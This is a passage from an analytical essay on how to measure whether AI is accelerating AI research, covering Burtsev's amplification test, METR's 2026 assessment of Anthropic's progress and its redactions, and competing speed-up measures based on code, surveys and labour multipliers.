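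Burtsev concludes that fast progress alone does not show that a system is amplifying its own improvement. More money, chips or researchers can speed up development without changing *R*, and a system with an *R* just above 1 may improve slowly at first. Amplification can also occur across an industry even when no single company achieves it. If two laboratories each have an *R* of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's, their combined *R* is 1.1.

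This test still depends on the scale. If feedback is immediate and outside research effort is constant, an *R* above 1 means only that Burtsev's score is accelerating. With the numbers above, *R* is 0.5, so the score's growth is slowing. But the score is a logarithm, and the number of the same tasks a dollar buys is rising faster and faster. As in the economists' model, the dividing line is constant percentage growth, and someone who cares about the number of completed tasks could reasonably draw it elsewhere.

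### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change.

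The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

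The choice of models matters too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

All these figures are ratios of slopes, so they also depend on how the index spaces its points. If the index used to rise 10 points a year and now rises 19, a rescaled version in which each recent point counted for about half as much would show no acceleration. The index spaces its points so that each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark question by the same factor. That is a sensible way to summarise test results, but it doesn't show that equal steps on the index are equal amounts of intelligence.

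The spacing matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets it if overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it might meet the threshold imminently, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3, which are well to either side of the threshold of 2.

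METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra says they cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with the continued acceleration, and Mowshowitz says they cover its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to rely largely on METR's word that it found no bottleneck likely to stop progress from accelerating further.

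METR also disagreed with Anthropic about earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Measuring research speed instead of intelligence

Kaplan's proposed measures for governing AI include how much AI speeds up AI research. This measure seems to avoid the problem of defining intelligence, because it compares only the time taken to get from the same start to the same finish. If a team with AI produces in six months a model that it would otherwise have produced in a year, AI has doubled the team's speed, whatever scale we use to measure the model.

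Nobody can observe how long the team would have taken without AI, so researchers use substitutes. METR compared recent progress with past progress on an index, so its result depends on the index's scale. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that the effect on AI development can't be seen from public benchmarks and that direct evidence has to come from inside AI companies. For example, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

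Code is only part of research. In one common economic model, if output depends on code raised to the power 1/3 and everything else raised to the power 2/3, eight times as much code doubles the output when everything else stays the same. Using similar assumptions, Kwa (2026) concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion, which assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025.

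Survey results also depend on what is asked. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of the work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People are also poor at estimating such effects. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed afterwards that they had been about 20 per cent faster. Reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) found that an internal staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how its questions were framed.

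Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a more exact definition. A "serial labor acceleration" of 4 means that AI helps a company as much as if every employee worked four times as fast without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. Its author doubted that Anthropic had reached that level.

Cotra works backwards from METR's result to a much higher number. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computing. If each used to supply half of the growth, doubling the rate of progress while computing grows as before requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. Discovering better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the computing for experiments stays the same, labour has to speed up ninefold, the square of three. Cotra's range is four- to ninefold at the start of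 the acceleration and perhaps tenfold now, because the easier ideas are found first. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

A researcher sped up tenfold is like one of Hutter's fast minds in a world that has not sped up. The researcher can think ten times as long about each result, but the chips take just as long to run each experiment, so a tenfold gain in labour might only double the pace of progress. A company could truthfully report that AI had sped up its research by a factor of 2 if it meant overall capability, 3 if it meant algorithms, or 10 if it meant labour.

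Measures of research speed also leave out what the research achieves, how far a system has come, and how much room is left for improvement. A company near a hard limit could do research twice as fast as before and have almost nothing left to gain. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and the pace may have changed less on work that is harder to grade.

Counting discoveries would make the choice of scale matter less, because their dates stay the same however intelligence is rescaled. In August 2026, Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs of acceleration. Someone still has to decide how much each discovery counts, though, because a simple tally would give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as a proof of a minor lemma.
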